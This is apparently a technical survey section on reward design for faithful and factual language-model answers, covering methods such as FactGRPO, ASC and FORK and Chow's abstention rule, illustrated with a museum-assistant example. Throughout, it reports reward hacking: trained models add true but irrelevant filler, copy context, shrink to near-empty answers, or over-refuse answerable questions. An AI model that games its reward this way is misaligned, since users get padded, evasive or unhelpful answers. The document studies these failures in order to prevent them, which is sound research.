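Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt five methods as their papers described them, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the methods on two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of longer writing tasks. The table shows some of the results for biographies and for 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which are hard to answer from memory. FactGRPO is the study's name for Chen and colleagues' reward.

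| Method | What the training favours | Claims per biography | Questions declined | Accuracy when attempted | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | | 27.6 | 81.2% | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | Higher supported share | 23.5 | 85.1% | 21.5% | 3.2% |
| FactAlign | F1@100 above the model's own average | 27.1 | 81.3% | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with less credit for declining | 29.8 | 82.2% | 18.0% | 3.2% |
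| FactGRPO | Supported claims ÷ (1 + all claims), plus relevance | 25.4 | 41.4% | 8.9% | 5.2% |
| FAITH | Answers or refusals that fit the model's estimated knowledge | 0.6 | 0.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

FAITH produced the tersest model. Its biographies averaged 3 words, down from 274, and had the highest precision of all the methods because answers that short leave little room for error. But it was also the least evasive model on SimpleQA, where it attempted all 1,000 questions and got 951 wrong, compared with 154 for the model without added training.

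FLAME shows a mild form of the opposite pattern. It attempted 149 SimpleQA questions instead of 188, giving 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones, so its accuracy on attempted questions rose. Whether that is evasive or sensible depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

For FAITH and FLAME, the example answers used in initial fine-tuning explain these results better than the reward does. Amatya and colleagues also tested the models right after this first stage. FAITH's biographies had already shrunk to 3 words, since its examples were short answers to quiz-style questions, and FLAME already declined 86.0% of SimpleQA questions. The later training, which uses the reward or preference data, changed precision and F1@K on the writing tasks by less than three points and short-answer accuracy by no more than 0.7 points.

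None of the five methods produced a substantial gain over the model without added training. After a filter removed irrelevant claims, only two improvements were statistically significant. FAITH had higher precision because it gave one-word answers, and FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies rose by 0.017. FactGRPO's reward gave credit for filler claims.

In the first stage of the study, the published FactAlign model made about as many claims as its starting model, roughly 45 per answer, but supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. FactAlign selects its training answers by F1@100, which includes recall. Amatya and colleagues could not repeat the gain when they trained a smaller model without part of the original data mixture. In the same stage, KnowRL collapsed into refusals under some training settings.

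To test the automatic scores, two of the study's authors labelled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of the checker, VeriScore. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their shared verdict on 84% of those. Among these claims, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so precision is probably higher than reported. If a checker like this served as a reward, it would penalize many well-supported claims, and a model could learn to leave out true claims that are hard to confirm.

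The lack of gains is weaker evidence about how the methods perform at full scale. The comparison covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and Amatya and colleagues trained small add-on modules, called adapters, instead of all the model's weights. They ran each method only once, often for less time than in the original work. FactGRPO received 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published amount. The original paper reported large gains in precision along with more supported claims, and such a short run can't rule out those gains.

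### Which rewards lead to which behaviour

The experiments that isolate the effect of a reward support the following picture.

| Reward | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| Supported share, no KL penalty | Very short answers without refusals, copied (Qwen3.5-9B) or empty (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Supported share with KL penalty | More refusals and shorter answers (Qwen), more copying (Llama) |
| The same with a copy penalty | Mostly refusals (Qwen3.5-9B), shorter answers (Llama) |
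| All-or-nothing | 27 to 56% fewer claims per answer |
| Entailment of a one-sentence summary, with KL penalty | Slightly shorter summaries with fewer details, except in the smallest model, whose summaries shrank by half |

Refusals rose mainly where a penalty blocked the easier options and the checker accepted the wording of a refusal. A developer who tracks both refusals and length would still miss a model that copies more at the same length.

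There is little evidence on larger models. In these experiments, the largest model trained directly on a faithfulness reward had 11 billion parameters and wrote single sentences. With a KL penalty, larger models changed less than smaller ones. Refusals rose by 18 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and by 39 in Qwen3.5-4B, and copying rose by 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 9 in Llama-3.2-3B. The summarisation researchers suggest this may be because a stronger starting model assigns lower probability to uninformative text, so the KL penalty discourages such text more strongly. But each comparison covers very few models, and Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B both collapsed without the penalty.

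The only result at 70 billion parameters comes from a rebuilt version of FLAME, a factuality method. A judge preferred its answers to those of a standard training pipeline in 37.7% of comparisons, while the original paper reported 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute the reward models and use a newer judge, so the drop may not come from the method.

Pham and colleagues count only full refusals, so they also miss partial answers at every size. If training taught the museum's assistant to give the hours and price but omit the notice about wheelchair access, the refusal rate would stay the same and the supported share might rise.

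## How can a reward favour fuller answers without paying for padding?

A reward that only counts errors favours saying less. Rewarding content as well can counter this, but the model may then add content nobody asked for. A checker that only tests whether the museum's passages support each sentence would miss this, because a supported sentence may still be one the visitor didn't want.

### A bonus for detail and a test of relevance

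Chen and colleagues combine three terms. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, the reward is

S ÷ (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × relevance

The first term is close to the share of claims that are supported. The second grows with the number of supported claims, though each additional one adds less. The third depends on relevance, which is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set how much detail and relevance count.

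They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
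| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Of these rewards, precision with detail does best on claim counts, with the highest supported share and many more supported claims than before, but its answers do worst when GPT-4o judges them. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A model in an early experiment was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

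Filler claims are statements that are true or supported but do not help to answer the question. They are an easy way to raise the reward because a model usually knows more safe facts about a broad subject than about the person or place in the question. Adding these facts raises both the share of claims that are supported and the detail term.

Filler can raise the reward even without a detail bonus. Suppose the museum's assistant gives the hours and the price, then adds facts from the museum's history page, each with a 0.95 chance of passing the checker. One such fact raises the expected first term from 0.583 to 0.675, and ten raise it to 0.865. With b at 0.1, the relevance judge can take away at most 0.1, so adding all ten would still raise the reward. In an answer that already has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, ten more safe facts would add only about 0.04, which is less than the answer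 would lose if the judge disapproved. The relevance term therefore discourages padding more effectively in long answers than in short ones.

The same arithmetic suggests some caution about the drop from 43.5% to 36.9%. In that 40-claim answer, one more supported claim adds 0.0064 through the first term but only 0.0003 through the detail term when a is 0.01. The published table has one result per setting, so some of the drop may be due to chance. The larger weight of 0.1 has a clearer effect, raising supported claims to 44.2 per answer and pushing the win rate below 50% despite the relevance judge.

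Controlling length is not enough to keep answers relevant. Chen and colleagues also used DPO to train a model on pairs of answers with similar lengths, preferring the better-supported one. Its supported share was 67.8%, and it made slightly more supported claims than the untrained model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. They chose precision and relevance without the detail bonus as their main reward.

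The gains did not appear in the short rerun by Amatya and colleagues. In biographies, the supported share of claims rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained some. But filler was no more common than with the other methods that wrote long answers, and a relevance filter removed 1.1 supported claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. In this short run, training with the reward seems to have left existing filler in place more than it added new filler. The true amount of filler may also be lower, because human labellers agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

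### Credit for each sentence the model writes itself

Instead of adding a bonus to the whole answer, Pham and colleagues decide sentence by sentence what earns anything. Their Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC) applies three tests:

- The sentence is not copied, by the same matching rule as in their other experiments.
- It is not vacuous. The checker reads the sentence with the question in place of the passages, and the sentence fails if the question alone supports it.
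- The passages support it, with a checker probability p above 0.5.

A sentence that fails any test earns 0. One that passes all three earns

credit = 1 − ln p ÷ ln 0.5

This is 0.26 at a probability of 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty, so a sentence that barely passes earns little.

ASC also makes GRPO compare sentences instead of whole answers. It pools the sentences from all the answers sampled for a question and calculates an advantage for each one. A copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence earns 0, the minimum credit, so it always has the lowest advantage in its group. If any sentence in the group earns credit, the mean is above 0 and the sentences that earn 0 have a negative advantage, which makes them less likely.

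For example, suppose a group has two answers, each with two good sentences. The first also has a copied sentence, so its supported share is 1, while the second has an unsupported one, so its share is 2/3. Ordinary GRPO gives +1 to every sentence in the first answer, including the copied one, and −1 to every sentence in the second, including the two good ones. If the checker's confidence in the good sentences is 100%, ASC gives +0.71 to all four good sentences and −1.41 to the copied and unsupported ones.

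This also removes the usual gain from leaving things out. Under a reward based on the supported share, deleting the unsupported sentence from the second answer would raise that share to 1 and increase the advantage of the remaining sentences. Under ASC, their credit would stay the same. The end-of-answer marker has an advantage of zero, so the update doesn't directly encourage the model to stop early.

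Pham and colleagues tested ASC on four models and five corpora, 20 settings in all. At the median, the share of the model's own sentences that the passages did not support fell by 38%, and the number that they did support rose by 46%. Two models not used in training judged whether the sentences were supported. Human annotators checked answers to 250 questions by Llama-3.1-8B and found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after ASC, compared with 33.2% before.

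The ablations on Qwen3.5-9B show what each part contributes. These are averages over the five corpora:

| Training | Own sentences unsupported | Supported own sentences per answer | Copied text | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| ASC without the copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| ASC without the vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
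| ASC with one advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| ASC with credit of 0 or 1 only | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |
| Sentence advantage, support test only | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% |

Without the copy test, the model's own sentences are slightly more reliable, but it writes fewer of them and copies more than it did before training. Scoring sentences separately isn't enough by itself either, because the version in the last row copies more than the untrained model and doesn't write more supported sentences of its own.

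The 46% increase overstates what a reader gains, because some of the new sentences replace copied ones. Where the corpora include reference answers, the model's coverage of their key points rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Two judge models rated the trained model's whole answers about the same as the untrained model's. ASC doesn't test for relevance, so if a visitor asked about prices, a supported sentence about the museum's café would earn full credit. A close paraphrase of a passage can also pass as the model's own writing, although the model trained with ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 settings.

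The main drawback of ASC is that its models rarely refuse. Refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 4.7% to 0.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the lost refusals were correct. On questions that the passages did not answer, a judge preferred the untrained model's refusal to ASC's answer. A refusal gets no reward if the checker finds it unsupported or vacuous, while even a weakly supported sentence gets some. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate objective for refusals.

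### One verdict on the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses an all-or-nothing reward called the binary retrieval-augmented reward. The researchers saved up to ten web pages for each training question in advance. During training, a search step picks the eight most relevant chunks of text, and a verifier model reads the whole answer alongside them, without splitting it into claims.

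The verifier checks only for contradictions, so a true claim that the evidence doesn't mention isn't penalised. This makes the reward more lenient than the all-or-nothing rewards that cut many supported claims in earlier experiments. The leniency is a problem when a model must answer from supplied passages. The museum's pages don't mention wheelchair access, so they don't contradict "step-free access throughout", and the invented reply could earn a reward of 1. The method is meant for factuality, where web pages chosen for the question give the verifier more evidence to check claims against.

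After training, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the lost claims were wrong. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, went from 54.7% to 53.9%. A model trained on a graded reward based on the share of claims that were supported fell to 42.2% on the same test, and it wrote irrelevant facts and broad, trivially true statements.

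Like other all-or-nothing rewards, the binary reward encourages brevity, and it scores "I don't know" as highly as a full correct answer. Whether it favours short answers in practice depends on what constrains the model.

The KL penalty works differently with this reward, however, because all passing answers score 1. At the ideal end point of penalised training, they therefore keep their original proportions to each other. Suppose the starting model writes a detailed answer 90% of the time and a brief one 10% of the time, and that 30% of the detailed answers pass but 90% of the brief ones do. Among passing answers, 75% are still detailed, so the model shifts towards brevity without abandoning detail. With a graded reward, training would keep favouring an answer that scored 1.00 over one that scored 0.95, even if the second contained far more information.

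When the researchers varied the KL coefficient, a value of 0.001 produced overly short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. Their main runs used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion one, so the safe value probably depends on the model. They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which may account for some of the preserved quality.

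A single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer worked, but the binary format alone does not explain why. Turning the share of supported claims into a pass or fail at 0.5 still hurt general quality. A graded score for the share of claims without contradictions also hurt it, and encouraged correct but less relevant statements.

On short questions, Qwen3-8B had little detail to preserve and learned to decline instead. It declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying fame, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

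### Testing a long answer with a short one

A short answer is much easier to check than a long one, because software can compare it with a known answer. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, use such checks to train a model on short and long answers together. Their framework, CANOE, starts from 10,000 synthetic questions built from Wikidata facts, each with a written context. In some contexts they replaced the true fact with a false one, so a model that answered from memory would be wrong.

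When trained on the short answers alone, the model learned to copy fragments of the context, even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o rated the quality of its long answers at 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model's.

CANOE's training method, Dual-GRPO, has the model write its reasoning, then a long answer, then a short one. The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

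- The short answer matches the known answer exactly.
- The long answer is good enough to replace the context. The software gives a model the question and the long answer, without the original context, and checks whether it can produce the correct short answer.
- The output follows the required format.

With these rewards, Llama-3-8B reached a quality score of 79.7. The share of its long answers with no unsupported statement rose from 66.6% to 74.6%, averaged over summarisation, text simplification and question answering.

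The second score checks that a long answer contains the key fact in a usable form, but it barely checks the other sentences. An invented detail lowers the score only if it misleads the model that reads the answer. A long answer that pasted in the entire context would also pass. Dual-GRPO therefore rewards an answer for including one particular fact, but not for covering everything the visitor asked for.

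The training questions also have answers in their contexts, so the model gets no practice in declining. In an example from Si and colleagues, a user asks what Greeks say when they break plates. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. The trained model reported that a character in a television comedy exclaims "Opa!" after breaking plates, and suggested that this might be a common Greek expression. Si and colleagues count this as an improvement, and the user gets a useful lead. A stricter grader might prefer the original reply, since the passage describes one episode of a comedy.

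### Adding precision to a rubric

A rubric lists the points that a good answer should cover, with a weight for each. Rewarding the weighted share of points covered encourages fuller answers, but it doesn't penalise anything else the answer contains. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical questions, and its answers became nearly four times as long. A judge preferred them to the answers the model gave before this training only 3.1% of the time.

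Their alternative, FORK, combines rubric coverage with a precision score. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, and a grader matches the units to the rubric points they address. Each rubric point has one credit to share equally among its matching units, so two sentences about the opening hours would get half a credit each. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct, and the reward is

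(1 + β²) × precision × coverage ÷ (β² × precision + coverage)

A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage. Suppose the museum rubric has three equally weighted points: the hours, the price, and a statement that the passages don't cover wheelchair access. With β at 1, a reply with one sentence on each point gets a reward of 1. Adding three sentences about the café halves precision and cuts the reward to 0.67. A reply that gives only the hours gets 0.5, because it covers one third of the points.

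These are the results on the medical questions:

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Length relative to untrained | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two extra points for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| FORK's formula, with necessity judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 1.8 | 44.0% |
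| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Adding "every part is needed" and "every claim is correct" to the rubric barely helped, because they are two criteria among many and a model can fail both and still score well. In FORK, low precision limits the whole reward. When Ryu and colleagues combined precision and coverage with a simple average instead, coverage fell to 26.2%, because higher precision could make up for missing content. With β at 1.25, FORK matched the coverage-only reward's 35.8% coverage with nearly twice the precision.

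The credit system also identified padding better than asking the grader directly did. In a test on 40 answers, removing the units it marked as unnecessary barely changed rubric coverage until about 40% of the text was gone.

FORK needs a rubric for every training question and depends heavily on its grader. The grader's judgements of necessity correlated only moderately (0.53) with the majority judgement of three stronger models. The grader also checks whether a unit is factually correct, not whether the supplied passages support it. A museum assistant would instead need a checker that tests for this support, and a rubric that requires only information found in the passages.

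### What each reward pays for

| Reward | What it pays for | Shortcuts still open |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, detail and relevance | Many supported claims in an answer that a judge prefers | Filler claims, especially in short answers |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | Supported sentences in the model's own words that say more than the question | Supported but irrelevant sentences, close paraphrases, answering when it should decline |
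| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | An answer without contradictions | Short answers, refusals, claims that the evidence doesn't address |
| Dual-GRPO | A correct short answer and a long answer that contains it | Extra invented sentences, copied context |
| FORK | Rubric points covered in few, correct sentences | Errors the grader misses, points the rubric leaves out |

For a museum assistant, combining ASC and FORK looks more promising than any single row. ASC's support test would catch the invented claim about access, and FORK's necessity credits would catch the sentences about the café. Even then, the notice about wheelchair access would need its own value, because ASC gives it no credit if the checker rejects it, the binary reward is the same with or without it, and FORK credits it only if the rubric's author included it.

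## How much should an abstention be worth?

A reward that favours fuller answers still needs a score for "I could not find an answer to your question". The model will guess if that score is too low and decline questions it could have answered if it is too high. Statisticians have studied this choice since the 1950s as the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to label an input.

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. Poor printing and noise in the devices made some characters hard to recognise. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) worked out when a machine should reject a character by giving each outcome a weight and minimising the expected loss. A second paper by Chow, in 1970, is the usual reference for what is now called Chow's rule.

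### Chow's rule

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. A correct answer earns r_c, a wrong one r_w and an abstention r_a. If the model answers, it earns on average

p × r_c + (1 − p) × r_w

Answering is better than abstaining when this exceeds r_a. Rearranged, the condition is

p > (r_a − r_w) ÷ (r_c − r_w)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2018) explains that Chow assumed abstaining is better than being wrong and worse than being right. If an abstention instead earns less than a wrong answer, the threshold is negative and the model should always answer, and if it earns more than a correct answer, the model should always abstain.

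Adding the same constant to all three payoffs changes nothing, because the formula contains only differences between them and the constant cancels. Multiplying all three by the same positive number cancels too. Any set of payoffs in Chow's range can therefore be rewritten as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where

λ = (r_a − r_w) ÷ (r_c − r_a)

The threshold is then λ ÷ (1 + λ), so a developer who wants a threshold of t should set λ to t ÷ (1 − t). Much of the older literature instead assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong one and c to an abstention, which puts the threshold at 1 − c.

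Published rewards can be compared on this scale. According to *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, the earlier method TruthRL uses +1, −1 and 0. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, uses +2, −1 and +1.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Equivalent λ | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
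| KnowRL | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Error penalty of 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Error penalty of 9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

KnowRL's +1 for declining is equivalent to an ordinary error penalty of 2, because subtracting 1 from each payoff gives +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that tests scored only on correctness are a main reason models still guess after training.

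Under the reward in the last row, from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a model should answer only when it is certain. Combes and Ferrie found the same problem in quantum measurement, where experimenters sometimes discard inconclusive results. If discarding results is not penalized, discarding all of them is as good as any other strategy. The model trained with the binary reward still answered nearly half of the PopQA questions, most likely because of the KL penalty.

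Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that Chow's rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

### Coverage and selective risk

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines two quantities for classifiers that may abstain, and researchers use them to see what a threshold does over many questions. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier labels. Selective risk is its average loss on those inputs, which is the error rate if every error counts as 1. Selective risk means little without coverage, because a classifier that abstains on every input makes no errors.

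Suppose the museum's assistant receives ten questions, and its chances of answering them correctly are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. It answers the questions where its chance is above the threshold and declines the rest.

| λ | Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 7.14 | 2.86 | 28.6% |
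| 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 80% | 6.74 | 1.26 | 15.8% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 7 | 70% | 6.19 | 0.81 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 6 | 60% | 5.49 | 0.51 | 8.5% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4 | 40% | 3.84 | 0.16 | 4.0% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Raising λ from 0 to 1 gives the visitors 0.40 fewer correct answers and 1.60 fewer wrong ones. Raising it from 3 to 9 gives them 1.65 fewer correct answers but only 0.35 fewer wrong ones. Each further reduction in errors loses more correct answers than the last, because the assistant usually gets the remaining questions right.

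Changing λ moves a model along its curve, but the position of the curve depends on how well the model can rank its answers from most to least reliable. A better ranking lowers the whole curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two confidence measures for the same image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When the classifier labelled 60% of the images, its error rate was 10% with one measure and more than 20% with the other.

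### A price or a maximum error rate

The penalties for abstentions and errors are often hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving system that can hand control back to the driver, where it's unclear how many unnecessary handovers are as bad as one crash. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) adds that the two penalties may not even be in the same units. A developer can avoid the comparison by setting a limit on the error rate and maximizing coverage under that limit.

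Geifman and El-Yaniv built a procedure that takes a trained classifier, tries confidence thresholds on a labelled sample, and picks one that keeps the true error rate below a chosen limit with 99.9% probability. They tested it on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that was wrong on 6.5% of images when it labelled them all. With a limit of 1%, it labelled 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a limit of 5%, it labelled 96.0% and was wrong on 4.9%.

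A third option, which Chow considered in 1957, is to fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same strategy when the probabilities are known. The classifier picks the best label for each input, accepts the inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, and rejects those above it. At the threshold, it may have to choose at random.

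In the museum example, suppose the error rate may not exceed 10%. The six safest questions have a selective risk of 8.5%, and adding the seventh raises it to 11.6%. The assistant reaches exactly 10% by answering the seventh question 45% of the time, because (0.51 + 0.45 × 0.30) ÷ 6.45 = 0.10. The threshold is 0.70, the assistant's chance of answering that question correctly. An error penalty of 7/3 gives the same threshold.

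A maximum error rate of 10% is thus much more permissive than an answering threshold of 0.9. The maximum applies to the average error rate, so very safe answers can offset riskier ones. With a threshold of 0.9, which applies to each answer, the assistant would answer only four questions, and its error rate would be 4%.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) let a user request a minimum accuracy. Their reward makes it optimal for the model to answer only when its chance of being right on that question exceeds the target. A model that knows its chances will then meet the target, but it can withhold answers that the user would have accepted.

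The two approaches also give different results when questions get harder. If the four safest questions were removed, the safest one left would have a 15% risk of error. The assistant would then have to decline everything under a 10% limit, but would still answer two questions with λ = 3. A penalty is also simpler to use for training because it gives each answer its own score, while an error rate is defined only over a set of answers.

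### Who should set the price?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each test question. The added sentence tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They suggest values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for t, which they call a confidence target. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.

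They acknowledge that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. If the target is announced, grading can be objective even if someone picked the number at random, just as students can accept a penalty for wrong answers if the exam paper states it. A single model can then also be the best at every target. If the target is hidden, a cautious model wins under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty.

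Stating the penalty in the prompt only works if models act on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested leading models of the time this way and found them "effectively penalty-blind". It instead trained a separate model for each λ, and these outperformed a single model trained to handle every λ.

He, He and colleagues have since trained one model to follow an accuracy target in the prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that their version of Qwen3-4B declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model became more cautious when asked to, but a user who requested 90% accuracy could not rely on getting it.

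A model's own confidence may also be too coarse for a precise target. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which compares models' decisions with their stated confidence, the open model SmolLM3 gave a confidence of exactly 75 for between 32% and 75% of items. With a threshold of 0.75, Chow's rule does not determine whether the model should answer or abstain on those items. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten levels of confidence. The highest, "Almost certain", covers 0.9 to 1, so those levels could not distinguish a target of 0.9 from one of 0.95.

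#### What happens after the model declines

Another approach bases the reward for abstaining on what the user will do next. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the value of a fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is higher than the fallback's value. If an expert would be right 80% of the time at no extra cost, that threshold is 0.8.

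Their model can also stop partway through its reasoning, as soon as its estimated chance of success falls below the fallback's value. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90%, it solved 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. According to the paper, a lower abstention reward yields higher accuracy among the answers given, but its stopping rule implies the opposite, because a lower reward makes the model continue with less promising attempts.

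At the museum, the fallback might be a telephone call to the information desk. Suppose the desk is right 95% of the time and calling costs the visitor 0.3 in effort. A correct answer is worth 1. A wrong answer about access costs a curious visitor 1 and a wheelchair user 4, whether it comes from the assistant or the desk. With the desk open, an abstention is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.60 to the curious visitor and 0.95 − 0.20 − 0.3 = 0.45 to the wheelchair user. With the desk closed, it is worth 0 to both. Chow's rule gives these thresholds:

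| Visitor | Desk open | Desk closed |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.89 | 0.80 |

If the assistant has a 0.85 chance of being right about access, it should answer the curious visitor whether or not the desk is open, but answer the wheelchair user only when the desk is closed, so no single confidence threshold works for every case.

The fallback's value can also vary with the question, since a problem too hard for one model may also be too hard for the next. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) describes a version of the reject option that passes rejected inputs to the best possible model and penalizes each rejection by the uncertainty that even that model would have left.

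#### One threshold for everyone

The standard theory allows the penalty for abstaining to vary between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states Chow's rule with a penalty c(x) that depends on the input x, and the model abstains when its best answer has a probability of at most 1 − c(x). The museum could set a high threshold for questions about access or allergies in the café, and a low one for questions about the architect. Someone would still have to choose the penalties, and the assistant may not know who is asking.

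*TIAR* objects to a fixed threshold for a different reason. With payoffs of +1, −1 and 0, the threshold is always 0.5, which the paper argues treats all questions as equally difficult. It proposes an abstention reward that rises to 1 when every sampled attempt at a question fails and falls to −1 when every attempt succeeds. But p already accounts for difficulty, since it is lower for harder questions. The proposed reward also leaves the threshold at 0.5, where answering and abstaining are still both worth 0. It widens the gap in reward between the right and the wrong decision on either side of the threshold, which may help training. It would make sense to change the threshold if an error did more harm, or if the user had a better or worse fallback.

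A faithfulness reward should give abstention a value that fits the product, and the fallback is the most concrete basis for setting that value. A developer can measure how often the information desk is right and how many visitors give up before they reach it. The harm from an error is harder to quantify, but the threshold for answering is not very sensitive to it once the penalty is large. Doubling the penalty λ from 9 to 18 only raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95.

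### Estimated probabilities

Chow's work assumed that the relevant probabilities are fully known, but a language model only has estimates. Suppose the museum's assistant estimates that its answers about prices are right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 65%. With λ = 3 it will answer, since 0.80 is above the threshold, and lose 0.40 points per question on average.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For the museum, this would mean a higher threshold for prices than for opening hours if the assistant is overconfident about prices. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) likewise states that the probabilities cannot be known exactly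 in practice.

Another remedy is to calibrate the confidence estimates before applying Chow's rule, as *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) does for agents that turn clinical questions into database queries.

The scoring in that work also suits document assistants, because an abstention earns 1 if the database has no answer to the question and 0 if it has one. If the chance that there is no answer is u, an abstention is worth u on average, and the threshold for answering becomes (λ + u) ÷ (1 + λ). With λ = 3, raising u from 0 to 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80. A museum assistant scored this way would have more reason to decline when its search seems to have missed the right page.

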